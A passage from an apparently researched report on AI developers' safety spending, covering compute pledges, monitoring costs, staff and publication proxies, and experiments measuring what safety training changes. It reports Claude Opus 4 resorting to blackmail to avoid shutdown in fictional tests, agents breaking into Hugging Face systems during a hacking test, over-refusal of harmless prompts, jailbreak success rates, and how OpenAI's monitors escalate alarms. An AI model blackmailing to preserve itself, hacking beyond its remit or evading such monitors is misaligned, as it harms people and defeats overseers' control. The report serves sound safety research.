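The announcement's wording fits the top row best. On that reading, the company would have committed half a percent of the resources it went on to use, though the pledge sounded like a fifth of its resources. The pledge would still have mattered a good deal in the first year or two, when the team existed.

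The word "secured" is also ambiguous, because companies contract for chips and data centres years before they use them. The gap between what a company has spent and what it has committed to spend can be large. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm, reports that Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. Its purchase commitments and leases came to about $895 billion, some of them running until 2045. A promise of 20% of "secured" resources could mean 20% of either total, or of something in between.

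OpenAI also changed its account of who would receive the computing resources. When Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company needed to "keep elevating" its safety work, and they put more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical approaches to future ones. In August 2024 Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. By that standard, OpenAI could keep the promise even if one team's budget fell short, because red-teaming, refusal training and monitoring elsewhere could all count towards it.

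That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 announcement, which introduced the compute together with a specific team and problem. A promise to the whole company is also much easier to keep. Under the inclusive rule, which counts all work with a safety benefit, most large developers could probably reach 20% without starting any new experiments. The evidence that Superalignment was short of compute is fairly strong, since several sources agree and one senior researcher has spoken on the record. Whether OpenAI broke its pledge is less certain, because the four years run until July 2027 and the company never defined what would count.

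Leike's complaint also bears on Anthropic's remark that safety research needs less compute than training. Kahn's source said a lack of chips held back the team's more ambitious ideas, although the team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one. Safety research may use little compute because it needs little or because managers give it little, and a share such as 6% is consistent with either explanation.

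### The cost of monitoring at OpenAI

OpenAI gave its estimate of monitoring overhead on August 18, 2026, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-hosting company, during a test of their hacking ability. The overhead covers safeguards during development, so it overlaps only partly with the work the 2023 pledge was supposed to support.

The system uses small detectors to inspect the model's internal activity at every word fragment it generates. They pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

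OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, a stronger model that was then unreleased, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored, though this varies substantially by workload. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that, according to a spokesperson, the figure reflects internal research. It therefore does not apply to ordinary ChatGPT traffic.

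The denominator here is only the inference that OpenAI monitors. If *m* is the amount of monitored inference for every unit of compute that OpenAI uses for purposes other than monitoring, monitoring's share of the total is

$$\frac{0.2m}{1 + 0.2m}$$

With *m* at 0.3, monitoring takes 5.7% of all compute, and with *m* at 0.1 it takes 2%. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* described the policy as devoting a fifth of a computing cluster to monitoring other models. That share is too high even for a cluster whose only work is monitored inference, where adding 20 units of monitoring to 100 units of work would make monitoring a sixth of the total. The share would be smaller in a cluster used for reinforcement learning, because some of the work there is updating the model's weights, which isn't inference.

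The 20% also excludes alignment research. OpenAI describes that work separately in the same statement and says it will "invest aggressively" in it, including in better detection of unsafe behaviour during training and more training in honesty, but gives no amount.

The statement also describes delays that a share of compute would not measure. Besides the two-week pause, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs, and it had not yet restarted a significant number of other workloads. The company wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". If the chips did other work in the meantime, OpenAI's compute bill would be about the same, but the company still gave up time in a race with its competitors. That time may have been worth more to it than the chips.

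Anthropic's figures on its own monitoring cover activity, not cost. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's live system checks agents' actions before they take effect, and that it blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions it analysed from August 2026. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority. Fifty transcripts a week is a light load for a small team, so nearly all of the cost of this monitoring must be compute and engineering, and a count of safety staff would capture little of it. The 6% may include this cost, depending on whether Anthropic's classifier labelled monitors as safety work.

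### What the financial filings add

Companies that sell shares to the public must publish audited accounts, which are more reliable than a blog post but cover different information. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US companies submit before a public share offering. On the cover, Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty does not set a minimum for safety spending.

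US accounting rules require a company to report its total R&D expense but not to divide it by purpose, so its accounts can be complete without a separate figure for safety. Sacra's summary of Anthropic's financial statements covers revenue, compute, financing charges and future commitments in some detail but gives no separate amount for safety. Anthropic's annual assessment of its work, the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), is organised around goals, such as solving the technical problems of AI safety, rather than budgets.

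The filings are more useful for estimating total spending than safety spending. Josh You found that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose about ninetyfold, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, or close to $40 billion a year. If safety's share had stayed constant, spending on safety compute would also have grown ninetyfold. If the share had fallen by three quarters, that spending would still have grown about 23-fold. The share is more relevant to whether Anthropic's commitment has weakened, and the amount to how much safety research is getting done.

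Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published details of their R&D costs in their share-offering prospectuses. Epoch AI used these in an analysis of what share of R&D compute spending goes to final training runs, which produce the models a company releases. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went to other R&D, such as experiments, trial runs and generating data.

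The cost of a final training run is therefore a poor denominator for safety spending, although it is often the only cost a developer reports. If each of these companies spent exactly 1% of its R&D compute on safety, that spending would equal 10.4% of the cost of final runs at OpenAI, 8.1% at Z.ai and 4.4% at MiniMax. OpenAI would appear to devote more than twice as large a share to safety as MiniMax, only because it did more other research for each model it released.

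Counting only the final training run would also leave out much of safety research, which takes place in experiments on smaller models and in tests of methods that never reach a product. If Anthropic's final runs took the same share of R&D compute as OpenAI's, then safety work at 6% of R&D compute would have cost more than 60% as much as the final runs. That comparison alone would give a very different impression of the company than the 6% figure does.

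The training costs that DeepSeek-AI and Xiaomi have reported don't isolate safety either, because each figure covers a whole stage of training.

### A rough estimate in dollars

Anthropic's accounts and its 6% can be combined into an approximate sum of money for the first half of 2026. Sacra gives the company's compute and infrastructure expense as $18.808 billion for the first nine months and $9.863 billion for the third quarter, which leaves $8.945 billion for January to June. Less than a third of that went to serving customers. Taking exactly a third gives

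$$\$8.945\text{ billion} \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.06 \approx \$358\text{ million}$$

or about $700 million a year at the same rate. This estimate depends on several assumptions, and some of them are shaky.

The estimate assumes that all compute not used for customers was R&D compute, as Anthropic defined it when calculating the 6%. But the accounts follow financial reporting rules, while the 6% comes from a classifier that sorted workloads, so the two may not count the same things as R&D. When staff use Claude to write emails or check contracts, that compute serves no customer and isn't AI R&D. "Infrastructure" may also include costs that don't appear in a log of chip use. Both would make the estimate too high. But the customer share was below a third, which would make it too low. A public breakdown of all compute by purpose, as Dean and Larsen propose, would remove most of this guesswork.

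It also assumes that one week in July was typical of the preceding six months, which is doubtful because the company was changing quickly. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter was larger than its bill for the whole first half. Applying the 6% to the third quarter, when Anthropic measured it, avoids this mismatch. The bill for that quarter averaged about $750 million a week. If two thirds of that was still R&D, safety work cost about $30 million in the week of the measurement. This is probably the most defensible dollar figure because it requires the least extrapolation.

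The last assumption is that 6% of the compute accounted for 6% of the cost. The price of compute varies by chip and by contract. According to Sacra, Anthropic attributed a fall in its third-quarter margin mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute, which cost more than its usual supply. If safety researchers used older or cheaper chips than everyone else, their share of the spending would be smaller than their share of the chip-hours.

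| Assumption changed | Safety compute, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | $358 million |
| R&D was half of the compute bill | $268 million |
| R&D was 80% of the compute bill | $429 million |
| Safety's usual share was 4% | $239 million |
| Safety's usual share was 8% | $477 million |
| Safety work used chips at half the hourly price of other R&D | $184 million |

Changing several assumptions at once would widen the range further. Spending on safety compute for the half-year seems likely to be in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, but the estimate is too uncertain to justify a second significant digit.

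These amounts leave out staff costs. R&D World, a trade magazine, puts Anthropic's total R&D for the first half of 2026 at $9.74 billion, which is more than its entire compute bill. If two thirds of the compute bill was R&D, about $3.8 billion of R&D money went to other things, such as salaries, share awards and data. Applying the 6% to the whole $9.74 billion would give $584 million, but that assumes safety's share of salaries equals its share of compute. Anthropic has said that safety research needs relatively little compute, which suggests that safety's share of salaries is higher. If safety accounted for a tenth of the $3.8 billion, that would add $380 million and roughly double the estimate.

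## Can outsiders estimate safety effort from staff, papers and ratings?

The dollar estimate for Anthropic was possible only because the company had published both a compute share and its accounts. Outsiders have neither for most developers, so they use visible proxies that should rise and fall with safety effort, usually published research, the number of safety staff, and grades from organisations that rate AI companies. None of these measures safety training alone. Papers mostly reflect safety research, headcounts depend on which teams someone includes, and ratings combine effort with policy and openness.

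### Counting publications

For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), Finke gathered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. Finke used a Google language model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a line with a few bends to each company's results over time.

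The fitted safety share rose for OpenAI, rose slightly for Google DeepMind and fell for Anthropic. Finke called Anthropic's fall the biggest surprise in the data, but suggested that the people behind products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, may simply have started to publish more.

The rounding resembles the OECD's practice of filing a project under its main objective. A title rated 51% likely to be about safety counts as one safety publication, and a title rated 49% counts as zero. The samples are also small. OpenAI's 59 posts come to about six a year, so reclassifying one would move its safety share in a typical year by about 17 percentage points, compared with about 6 for Anthropic and just over 1 for Google DeepMind. Finke noted in a cross-post with extra caveats that even the 90% confidence intervals for the companies overlap or nearly do.

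Finke's main reservation was that the count treats every item equally, though a blog post on a company's front page and an indexed paper are quite different. OpenAI also seems to set a higher bar for a post than Anthropic does. Finke thought a better count would use preprints and perhaps weight them by number of authors.

Readers of the cross-post also pointed out that the count missed Anthropic's separate alignment site, where the company puts many safety posts. If Anthropic moved more of its safety writing there over the years, that alone could produce a falling trend. They also noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its Gemini language models, which lowers its safety share.

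One commenter doubted that public data could answer the question at all, because the leading companies rarely publish research that improves their best models. Finke had expected successful results to appear after six months or so. I​f the commenter is right, published work overstates safety's share of all research, and by an amount that depends on publishing policy:

$$\text{published safety share} = \frac{s\,p_s}{s\,p_s + (1-s)\,p_c}$$

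Here *s* is safety's true share of research, and *p*ₛ and *p*꜀ are the fractions of safety and other research that the company publishes. Suppose safety is 10% of the company's research, and the company publishes 50% of its safety research and 10% of its other research. Safety's share of published research is then 36%. If the company starts publishing 20% of its other research, that share drops to 22%, although nobody has changed what they work on. Publishing policy can also restrict the release of safety research. Finke had heard from safety researchers at Google DeepMind that permission to publish was harder to get there.

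An earlier count shows how much the result depends on the search. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. It included a paper if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author listed the company as an affiliation. It did not count the companies' other research, so it does not show what share of their research was about safety.

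Of the 80 papers, 31 were about improving human feedback, 19 about interpretability, 10 about robustness and 9 about safety evaluations. None was about controlling models that might be misaligned, which OpenAI now lists among its safety teams' projects. The human feedback papers are the hardest to classify, and a strict rule that excluded them all as joint work would cut the total to 49.

The first version of the mapping left out relevant papers because of a bug in the code, and Delaney and colleagues issued a correction in September 2024. The list still had gaps. Arthur Conmy commented under Stein-Perlman's post *IAPS* (2024), which linked to the mapping, that the data missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability output. An omission of that size could easily change a ranking of three companies. It could also affect other research, because *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research*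 (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) drew on the same list for its study of 9,439 papers from companies and universities.

Even a complete list would not show how good the papers were, as Stein-Perlman pointed out. It also would not show what resources went into them. OpenAI's Superalignment team, for example, published even while it was short of chips.

### Counting staff

The most recent staff estimate comes from a Bloomberg column published in March, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees.

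Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 and xAI's at two or three. If those figures come from the same count, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 170 between them. The total should be treated as rough because it comes without a definition of a safety role, which could include alignment researchers, red-teamers, policy staff and people who handle abuse reports.

The companies could answer much of this question themselves, but they have mostly declined. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked developers to list their technical safety teams with the approximate number of full-time-equivalent staff. OpenAI named two leaders, for Safety Systems and Alignment, and eight subteams and projects. Anthropic named its alignment, interpretability, red-teaming and safeguards teams "and more". Neither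 gave a staff number, and the published answers contain none from Google DeepMind. The Chinese developer Z.ai reported "10+" people in a centre that works on immediate product safety.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that there were 604 full-time-equivalent technical safety staff across all organisations. It based its figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind partly on their research agendas and published work, and noted that these figures may be too low because both companies were growing fast. Staff numbers estimated this way can't independently confirm a count of papers, because they are partly based on papers themselves.

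Counting staff by team name can overstate or understate how many people do a given kind of safety work. Meta's survey answer includes a single "Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment" team, whose members might do evaluation, training or research. When OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024, such a count would have fallen by about 25 people, even if some of them continued the same work in another group.

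Part-time safety work is harder to count. The Future of Life Institute asked companies to count each person once, by primary team, which prevents double counting. But if 40 engineers on a post-training team each spend a quarter of their time on refusals and honesty, they do the work of ten full-time people and add nothing to the safety headcount. This matters most for safety training because so much of it is joint work. Headcounts also leave out contractors who rate answers and AI agents that run experiments.

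The share of staff who work on safety can also fall because a company hires more people for other work, such as sales. In an analysis of job postings, Epoch AI found that sales and related roles grew over a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. A company with 200 safety staff among 4,000 employees has a safety share of 5%. If it hires 2,000 salespeople, the share falls to 3.3%, even though the same 200 people are doing the same work. Safety staff as a fraction of research staff would be a better measure, but the companies don't publish their number of researchers either.

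### What the ratings measure

The AI Safety Index gives nine companies letter grades on the US university scale. Its summer 2026 edition uses 37 indicators in six domains and evidence gathered up to June 3. Seven outside experts read the evidence and graded the companies in the domains they knew. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. It set no weights for the indicators, so one expert might give the most weight to a company's published research and another to its plans.

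Anthropic scored 2.66 (C+), OpenAI 2.28 (C) and Google DeepMind 2.01 (C). None of the 37 indicators measures spending or the number of safety staff. The two closest indicators, both in the existential safety domain, cover published technical safety research and support for outside researchers, which can include funding. If reviewers weighted the indicators within that domain equally, these two would make up about 8% of the overall score.

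Most of the others concern policies, evaluations and disclosure, such as whistleblower protection, bug bounties, military contracts and positions on legislation. Four indicators use safety benchmarks, which test how models behave and so reflect the results of training rather than its cost. A company could double its safety research budget with little change in its grade, or improve its grade by publishing a better whistleblowing policy, which may be valuable but costs very little. One indicator is whether a company returned the survey, and OpenAI and Anthropic both returned it without staff numbers.

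The survey did produce a few dollar figures. OpenAI wrote that its nonprofit foundation had initially committed $25 billion to curing disease and "AI resilience", with at least $1 billion to follow within a year. It also described $2 million in grants for research on AI and mental health. The $25 billion combines medicine with safety and comes from the foundation rather than the company's R&D budget, so it can't replace the missing figure for the company's safety budget.

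The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that because companies control what they disclose, reviewers can't easily tell poor practice from poor transparency, and the institute has to assume that official statements are true.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is designed to measure disclosure. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, giving one point for each adequate disclosure about a flagship model. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, and their responses raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

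This index comes closer to covering inputs. Its indicators include the total compute used to build a model (including experiments), how the developer divides compute among its teams, how it organises its staff, and what the model cost. Disclosing the division among teams might reveal what share of compute goes to safety. But OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero on all nine compute indicators, and Google scored on one. None of the three disclosed an organisation chart or a total cost.

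IBM, which scored 95 out of 100 for transparency, estimated that one of its Granite models cost $10 million, including $2 million for post-training and related experiments. That is more detail than the largest developers have given, but it doesn't separate safety from the rest of post-training. A company could therefore get a perfect transparency score without giving a figure for its safety effort. A high score also doesn't imply a large effort, since a company gets the same point for disclosing a small safety team as a big one.

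### Do the proxies agree?

| Proxy | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety share of publications, to 2025 (Finke) | Falling | Rising | Rising slightly |
| Full-time safety staff, March 2026 (Olson, via Mentat) | Part of about 170 shared with Google DeepMind | About 200 | Part of about 170 shared with Anthropic |
| AI Safety Index, summer 2026, with change since winter 2025 | 2.66; C+, unchanged | 2.28; C, down from C+ | 2.01; C, unchanged |
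| Transparency Index, 2025, with change since 2024 | Highest of the three; down 5 points | Lowest of the three; down 14 points | Middle; down 6 points (Google as a whole) |

Both indexes rank Anthropic first, but they rank the other two companies differently. OpenAI ranks first by headcount, with 200 safety staff to the other two companies' combined 170. The order might be different by share of employees. If Anthropic had half of those 170, for example, its share would exceed OpenAI's as long as its total workforce was less than about 43% as large. Finke's data suggest no clear leader between Anthropic and OpenAI, and Finke thought that people judging the two by recent output alone might rank them equally.

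Anthropic's first place in both indexes is weaker evidence than it looks. Two unrelated rankings that each picked a leader at random from three companies would pick the same one a third of the time. These rankings are also related, since both reward companies for telling the public more. In Anthropic's favour, though, companies that write their own reports for the Transparency Index tend to score higher, and Anthropic did not submit one in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers had to prepare its report, while OpenAI and Google wrote their own.

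The measures agree even less on trends. OpenAI's safety share rose in the publication count while its score fell in both indexes. Those declines are uncertain. OpenAI's 2.28 in the Future of Life Institute's index was 0.02 short of a C+, and the institute had added two indicators and a new reviewer since the previous edition. The Transparency Index changed far more, with 55 entirely new indicators and only 9 carried over unchanged, so its 2024 and 2025 scores are hard to compare.

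The measures also cover different periods. The Transparency Index examined models current in May 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, whereas the headcount dates from March 2026. If a company reorganised its safety work in between, the two measures could disagree even if both were accurate. But the simplest explanation is that the proxies measure different things, and averaging them would not give a better estimate of a company's safety budget. They are better at identifying extremes. A company with two or three safety staff and a failing grade, like xAI, is very probably putting less into safety than the other three.

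### Checking a proxy against internal accounts

To find out whether a proxy works, someone would have to compare it with a company's internal records for the same period. The relation between the two can be written as

$$P = k \times E$$

where *E* is safety effort according to the records, *P* is the proxy, and *k* is the amount of visible output per unit of effort. Comparing companies by *P* works only if *k* is similar at each of them. Following one company over time works only if its *k* stays roughly constant. Suppose that a company's safety research staff grow by 20% while stricter publication rules cut papers per researcher by a quarter. Its output of papers falls by 10%, and an outsider would report a decline in effort that never happened.

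The records would need to match what each proxy is supposed to track. For papers, they would need to show the hours and compute spent on safety research, probably some months before publication. For headcounts, they would need to show staff time by task, including part-time work by other teams. All companies would also have to use the same rule for joint work.

Anthropic's figure of 6% of R&D compute covers one week in July 2026, after Finke's data end and four months after Olson's column, so it can't test either. Even if the dates matched, one week at one company could not show whether a proxy ranks companies correctly or tracks changes over time. That would take data from several companies and several periods, and ideally a test on a company whose records were not used to choose the proxy.

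Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators from several organisations and give them access to internal data comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. They may be able to compare staff and compute records with the public proxies and publish only how closely the two correlate, without revealing the budgets. OpenAI could allow a much simpler check by saying how many full-time safety staff it had in March 2026, using the definition in the survey it has already answered, so that the number can be compared with 200.

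## What does more safety training change in a single model?

Researchers can measure what safety training changes by giving several copies of one model different amounts of it and running the same tests on each copy. The copies share their architecture and pretraining, so any difference in behaviour comes from the added training or from chance. Comparisons between different companies' models lack this control, and budgets, headcounts and ratings don't show what safety training changes.

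A dose-response experiment, to use the term from drug trials, produces a curve with the amount of training on one axis and the rate of bad behaviour on the other. If *m*(*x*) is the rate after *x* units of training, two kinds of return follow from the curve:

$$\text{average return} = \frac{m(0) - m(x)}{x} \qquad \text{marginal return} = \frac{m(x_1) - m(x_2)}{x_2 - x_1}$$

Suppose 1,000 refusal examples cut harmful answers from 40% to 10%, and another 1,000 cut them to 8%. The average reduction is 16 percentage points per 1,000 examples, but the second 1,000 lowered the rate by only 2 points. A company deciding whether to train further needs to know this marginal reduction, not the average.

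### Early experiments

*Llama 2* (2023) describes an experiment in which Meta trained versions of its Llama 2 model on the same set of about 0.9 million helpfulness examples, plus 0, 1, 10, 25, 50 or 100% of a set of about 0.1 million safety examples. With more safety data, the average safety score rose and the worst answers gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score hardly changed, perhaps because the model already had so much helpfulness data. Both scores came from the kind of reward model that Meta also used in training, so they aren't an independent check.

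The extra safety data also made the model refuse more harmless requests. When trained on all of it, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary requests. The rate was much higher on 210 prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, such as one asking for a recipe for Christmas Crack, a sweet.

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, used much less safety data. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions and trained three models of 7 or 13 billion parameters on the mixtures. Harmfulness started to fall with the first 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the main model scored 77.16% with no safety examples and 77.09% with 2,000.

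But with 2,000 safety examples, the model gave needlessly cautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, such as a question about killing weeds. The test's designers chose those prompts to provoke this fault, so the rate in ordinary use would be far lower. Models trained to decline harmful questions were also more likely to comply with harmful instructions than models whose safety examples were phrased as instructions. Bianchi and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, which are deliberate attempts to trick the models.

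Neither experiment separated the amount of data from its quality. *MART* (2023), a paper on automated red-teaming, found that safety did not rise steadily as the training set grew, because the researchers got more examples only by accepting lower-quality ones.

### A longer curve, with two grades of data

A more recent experiment does separate the two. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on pairs of answers to the same prompt. Their method, direct preference optimisation, makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the other less likely, without a separate reward model. They used a public set of 63,094 pairs and a filtered subset of 5,406 in which one answer was clearly safe and the other clearly unsafe. They then measured how often the model gave harmful help in response to a jailbreak instructing it not to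 refuse.

| Training pairs | Jailbreak success, unfiltered data | Jailbreak success, filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.9% | 34.9% |
| 100 | 34.6% | 33.9% |
| 1,000 | 31.4% | 24.0% |
| 2,000 | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| 5,000 (filtered: 5,406) | 25.0% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 19.8% | – |
| 20,000 | 16.3% | – |
| 40,000 | 12.2% | – |
| 63,094 | 9.9% | – |

The researchers got a much safer model by discarding 91% of the data. Many of the discarded pairs presumably contained two safe answers or two unsafe ones, which teach the model little about the difference. Within each column, more data still helped, although the first 100 pairs did almost nothing. Adding filtered data kept improving safety up to the full set, while adding unfiltered data eventually helped less. The last 23,000 unfiltered pairs lowered the success rate by 2.3 points, less than half the drop from the second thousand. Because the training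 recipe stayed the same, larger sets also meant more training steps, so the table shows the combined effect of data and compute.

The side effects varied between models. After training on the filtered pairs, the small model refused 69.2% of a set of safe prompts, up from 47.6%. With the same training, the refusal rate rose from 3.2% to 5.2% for Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from the same family, and fell from 10.8% to 8.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Averaged across the three models, general knowledge and maths scores hardly changed, but the coding score fell from 74.7% to 71.3%.

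Guan and colleagues also tested whether the safety training would last. They trained each model further on 20,000 harmless examples of following instructions, with no safety data. On the small model, the jailbreak's success rate rose from 0.3% to 17.0%. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the success rate of a different jailbreak, which uses role-play, rose from 6.7% to 86.9%. The copies without the safety training also got worse (to 51.9% and 96.2%), so the safety training still gave some protection. But a developer who improves a model after safety training may have to repeat part of that training.

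### Teaching reasons as well as behaviour

The most informative experiments on a commercial model come from Anthropic. In 2025 it tested models from several companies in fictional situations where they worked as agents and could use unethical means to protect their goals or avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. Most of the alignment training for the Claude 4 models had used chats without tools. When Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its usual training on a smaller model, misalignment fell slightly and then levelled off early, so more of the same training would probably have helped very little.

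Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, therefore tried different training material on Claude Sonnet 4. Their main measure was the average misalignment rate across three tests that give the model an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They first generated about 10,000 similar dilemmas and trained the model on answers in which it behaved well, but this reduced misalignment only from 22% to 15%.

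Next they sampled new answers with an extra instruction, such as to think carefully about an AI agent's role and respect rules and human decisions. They deleted the instruction before training, so the model trained only on the answers. These answers were more likely to explain the ethical reasons for behaving well. In a third dataset, the user rather than the AI faces the dilemma and asks for advice, for example about getting around an oversight rule. The assistant replies thoughtfully and in line with Anthropic's constitution.

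| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Size, in tokens (word fragments) | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behaviour with reasons | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The two datasets with reasons allow a marginal-return calculation. The first 29 million tokens cut misalignment from 22% to 3%, and the next 56 million cut it from 3% to 1%:

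$$\frac{22 - 3}{29} \approx 0.66 \qquad \frac{3 - 1}{85 - 29} \approx 0.036 \quad \text{points per million tokens}$$

The later tokens reduced misalignment by about one eighteenth as much as the early ones. This figure is rough because the rates are rounded to whole percentages, so the second drop could be anywhere from one to three points. It also depends on measuring in percentage points. Proportionally, the extra data did well, since about three times as much data cut the remaining misalignment to about a third. Those last two points might matter a lot to a company whose agents make millions of decisions.

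The advice dataset reduced misalignment by about 7 points per million tokens, roughly ten times the reduction per token from the first 29 million tokens of dilemmas. But its 3 million tokens understate the effort involved, because they leave out discarded drafts and the staff time spent trying other datasets, which the researchers describe as one of the most important parts of the work. For each example, Claude invented a scenario, drafted and revised a prompt, wrote a reply, and then rewrote the reply with the relevant part of the constitution in view. When the researchers skipped this last rewrite, misalignment was 19%, so nearly all of the benefit depended on it.

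Training on the advice also transferred better to unfamiliar situations. On a broader automated assessment, the model trained on the advice showed less misaligned behaviour overall than the models trained on dilemmas like those in the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that was trained on such dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A low score on a familiar test can therefore exaggerate how much the training improved the model's behaviour, and may also hide misbehaviour in other situations from the people looking for it.

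Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on synthetic documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well, rather than on conversations, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The rate continued to fall as the collection grew to about 350 million tokens, though the smaller collections also differed somewhat in content.

To see whether these gains would last, the researchers put four versions of a smaller model through reinforcement learning. The versions that started out better aligned stayed better aligned than the others. But this reinforcement learning was itself meant to make the models harmless, so it was a gentler test than a long run of coding tasks. Production models provide some further evidence. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had never resorted to blackmail in this evaluation. Those models had been through full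 production training, but the company had changed several things at once, and Haiku 4.5, like Sonnet 4.5, had been trained on similar dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues give no figures for coding or reasoning ability, so we don't know whether the training made the models less useful.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

Training on advice changes what a model tends to do with its abilities, whereas filtering the pretraining data is meant to keep some abilities out. *Deep Ignorance* tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with different filters for text about dangerous biology. One filter rejected any document containing at least two terms from a keyword list. A more selective version sent those documents to a classifier, which let many of them back in. Either filter could be used in the main stage of pretraining and in the short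 final stage.

| Filter in main stage | Filter in final stage | Hazardous biology score | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 30.4% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 30.5% | 57.4% |

Guessing would score about 25% on the biology questions, so filtering removed roughly two thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Rejecting every document with two listed terms, instead of using the classifier to decide, lowered the hazardous score by only another 0.6 points and lowered general ability by a further 1.9 points. That is a poor trade-off if the difference is real, but some of it could be chance, since one of the general tests moved by 7 points between models for no obvious reason.

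The most thorough filtering added only 0.83% to the training compute, and about 70% of that went into building the filter. A developer could reuse the filter on another model, and filtering the same text for a larger model would take no more compute. The percentage might therefore be lower at a large company.

Hazardous knowledge that the models had never learned was hard to add later. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, more than ten times as much as the best post-training methods in the comparison could withstand. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text did not give them the knowledge either, though it quickly undid one of those other methods. The preference training in Guan and colleagues' experiment was much less durable, losing a lot of its effect after 20,000 harmless examples.

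A filtered model could still answer dangerous questions, however, when the researchers gave it a document containing the answer, as a web search might. Adding a post-training defence helped, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied documents. Other researchers have had less success filtering out toxic text, and their filtered models were sometimes easier to trick. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from relatively few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything.

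The researchers also had Claude write false versions of the biology papers and added them to the training data, hoping to confuse the model further. This did not improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the hazardous score. Adding text can help with a model's tendencies, though. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding synthetic text to the pretraining mix made models better aligned and complemented post-training, with a marginal effect on general capabilities.

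### Helpful-only models

Developers sometimes make a helpful-only version of a model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. They use it mainly to find out what the model can do, since a model may refuse a task it is able to perform. Comparing it with the released version also gives a rough idea of what safety training as a whole changes.

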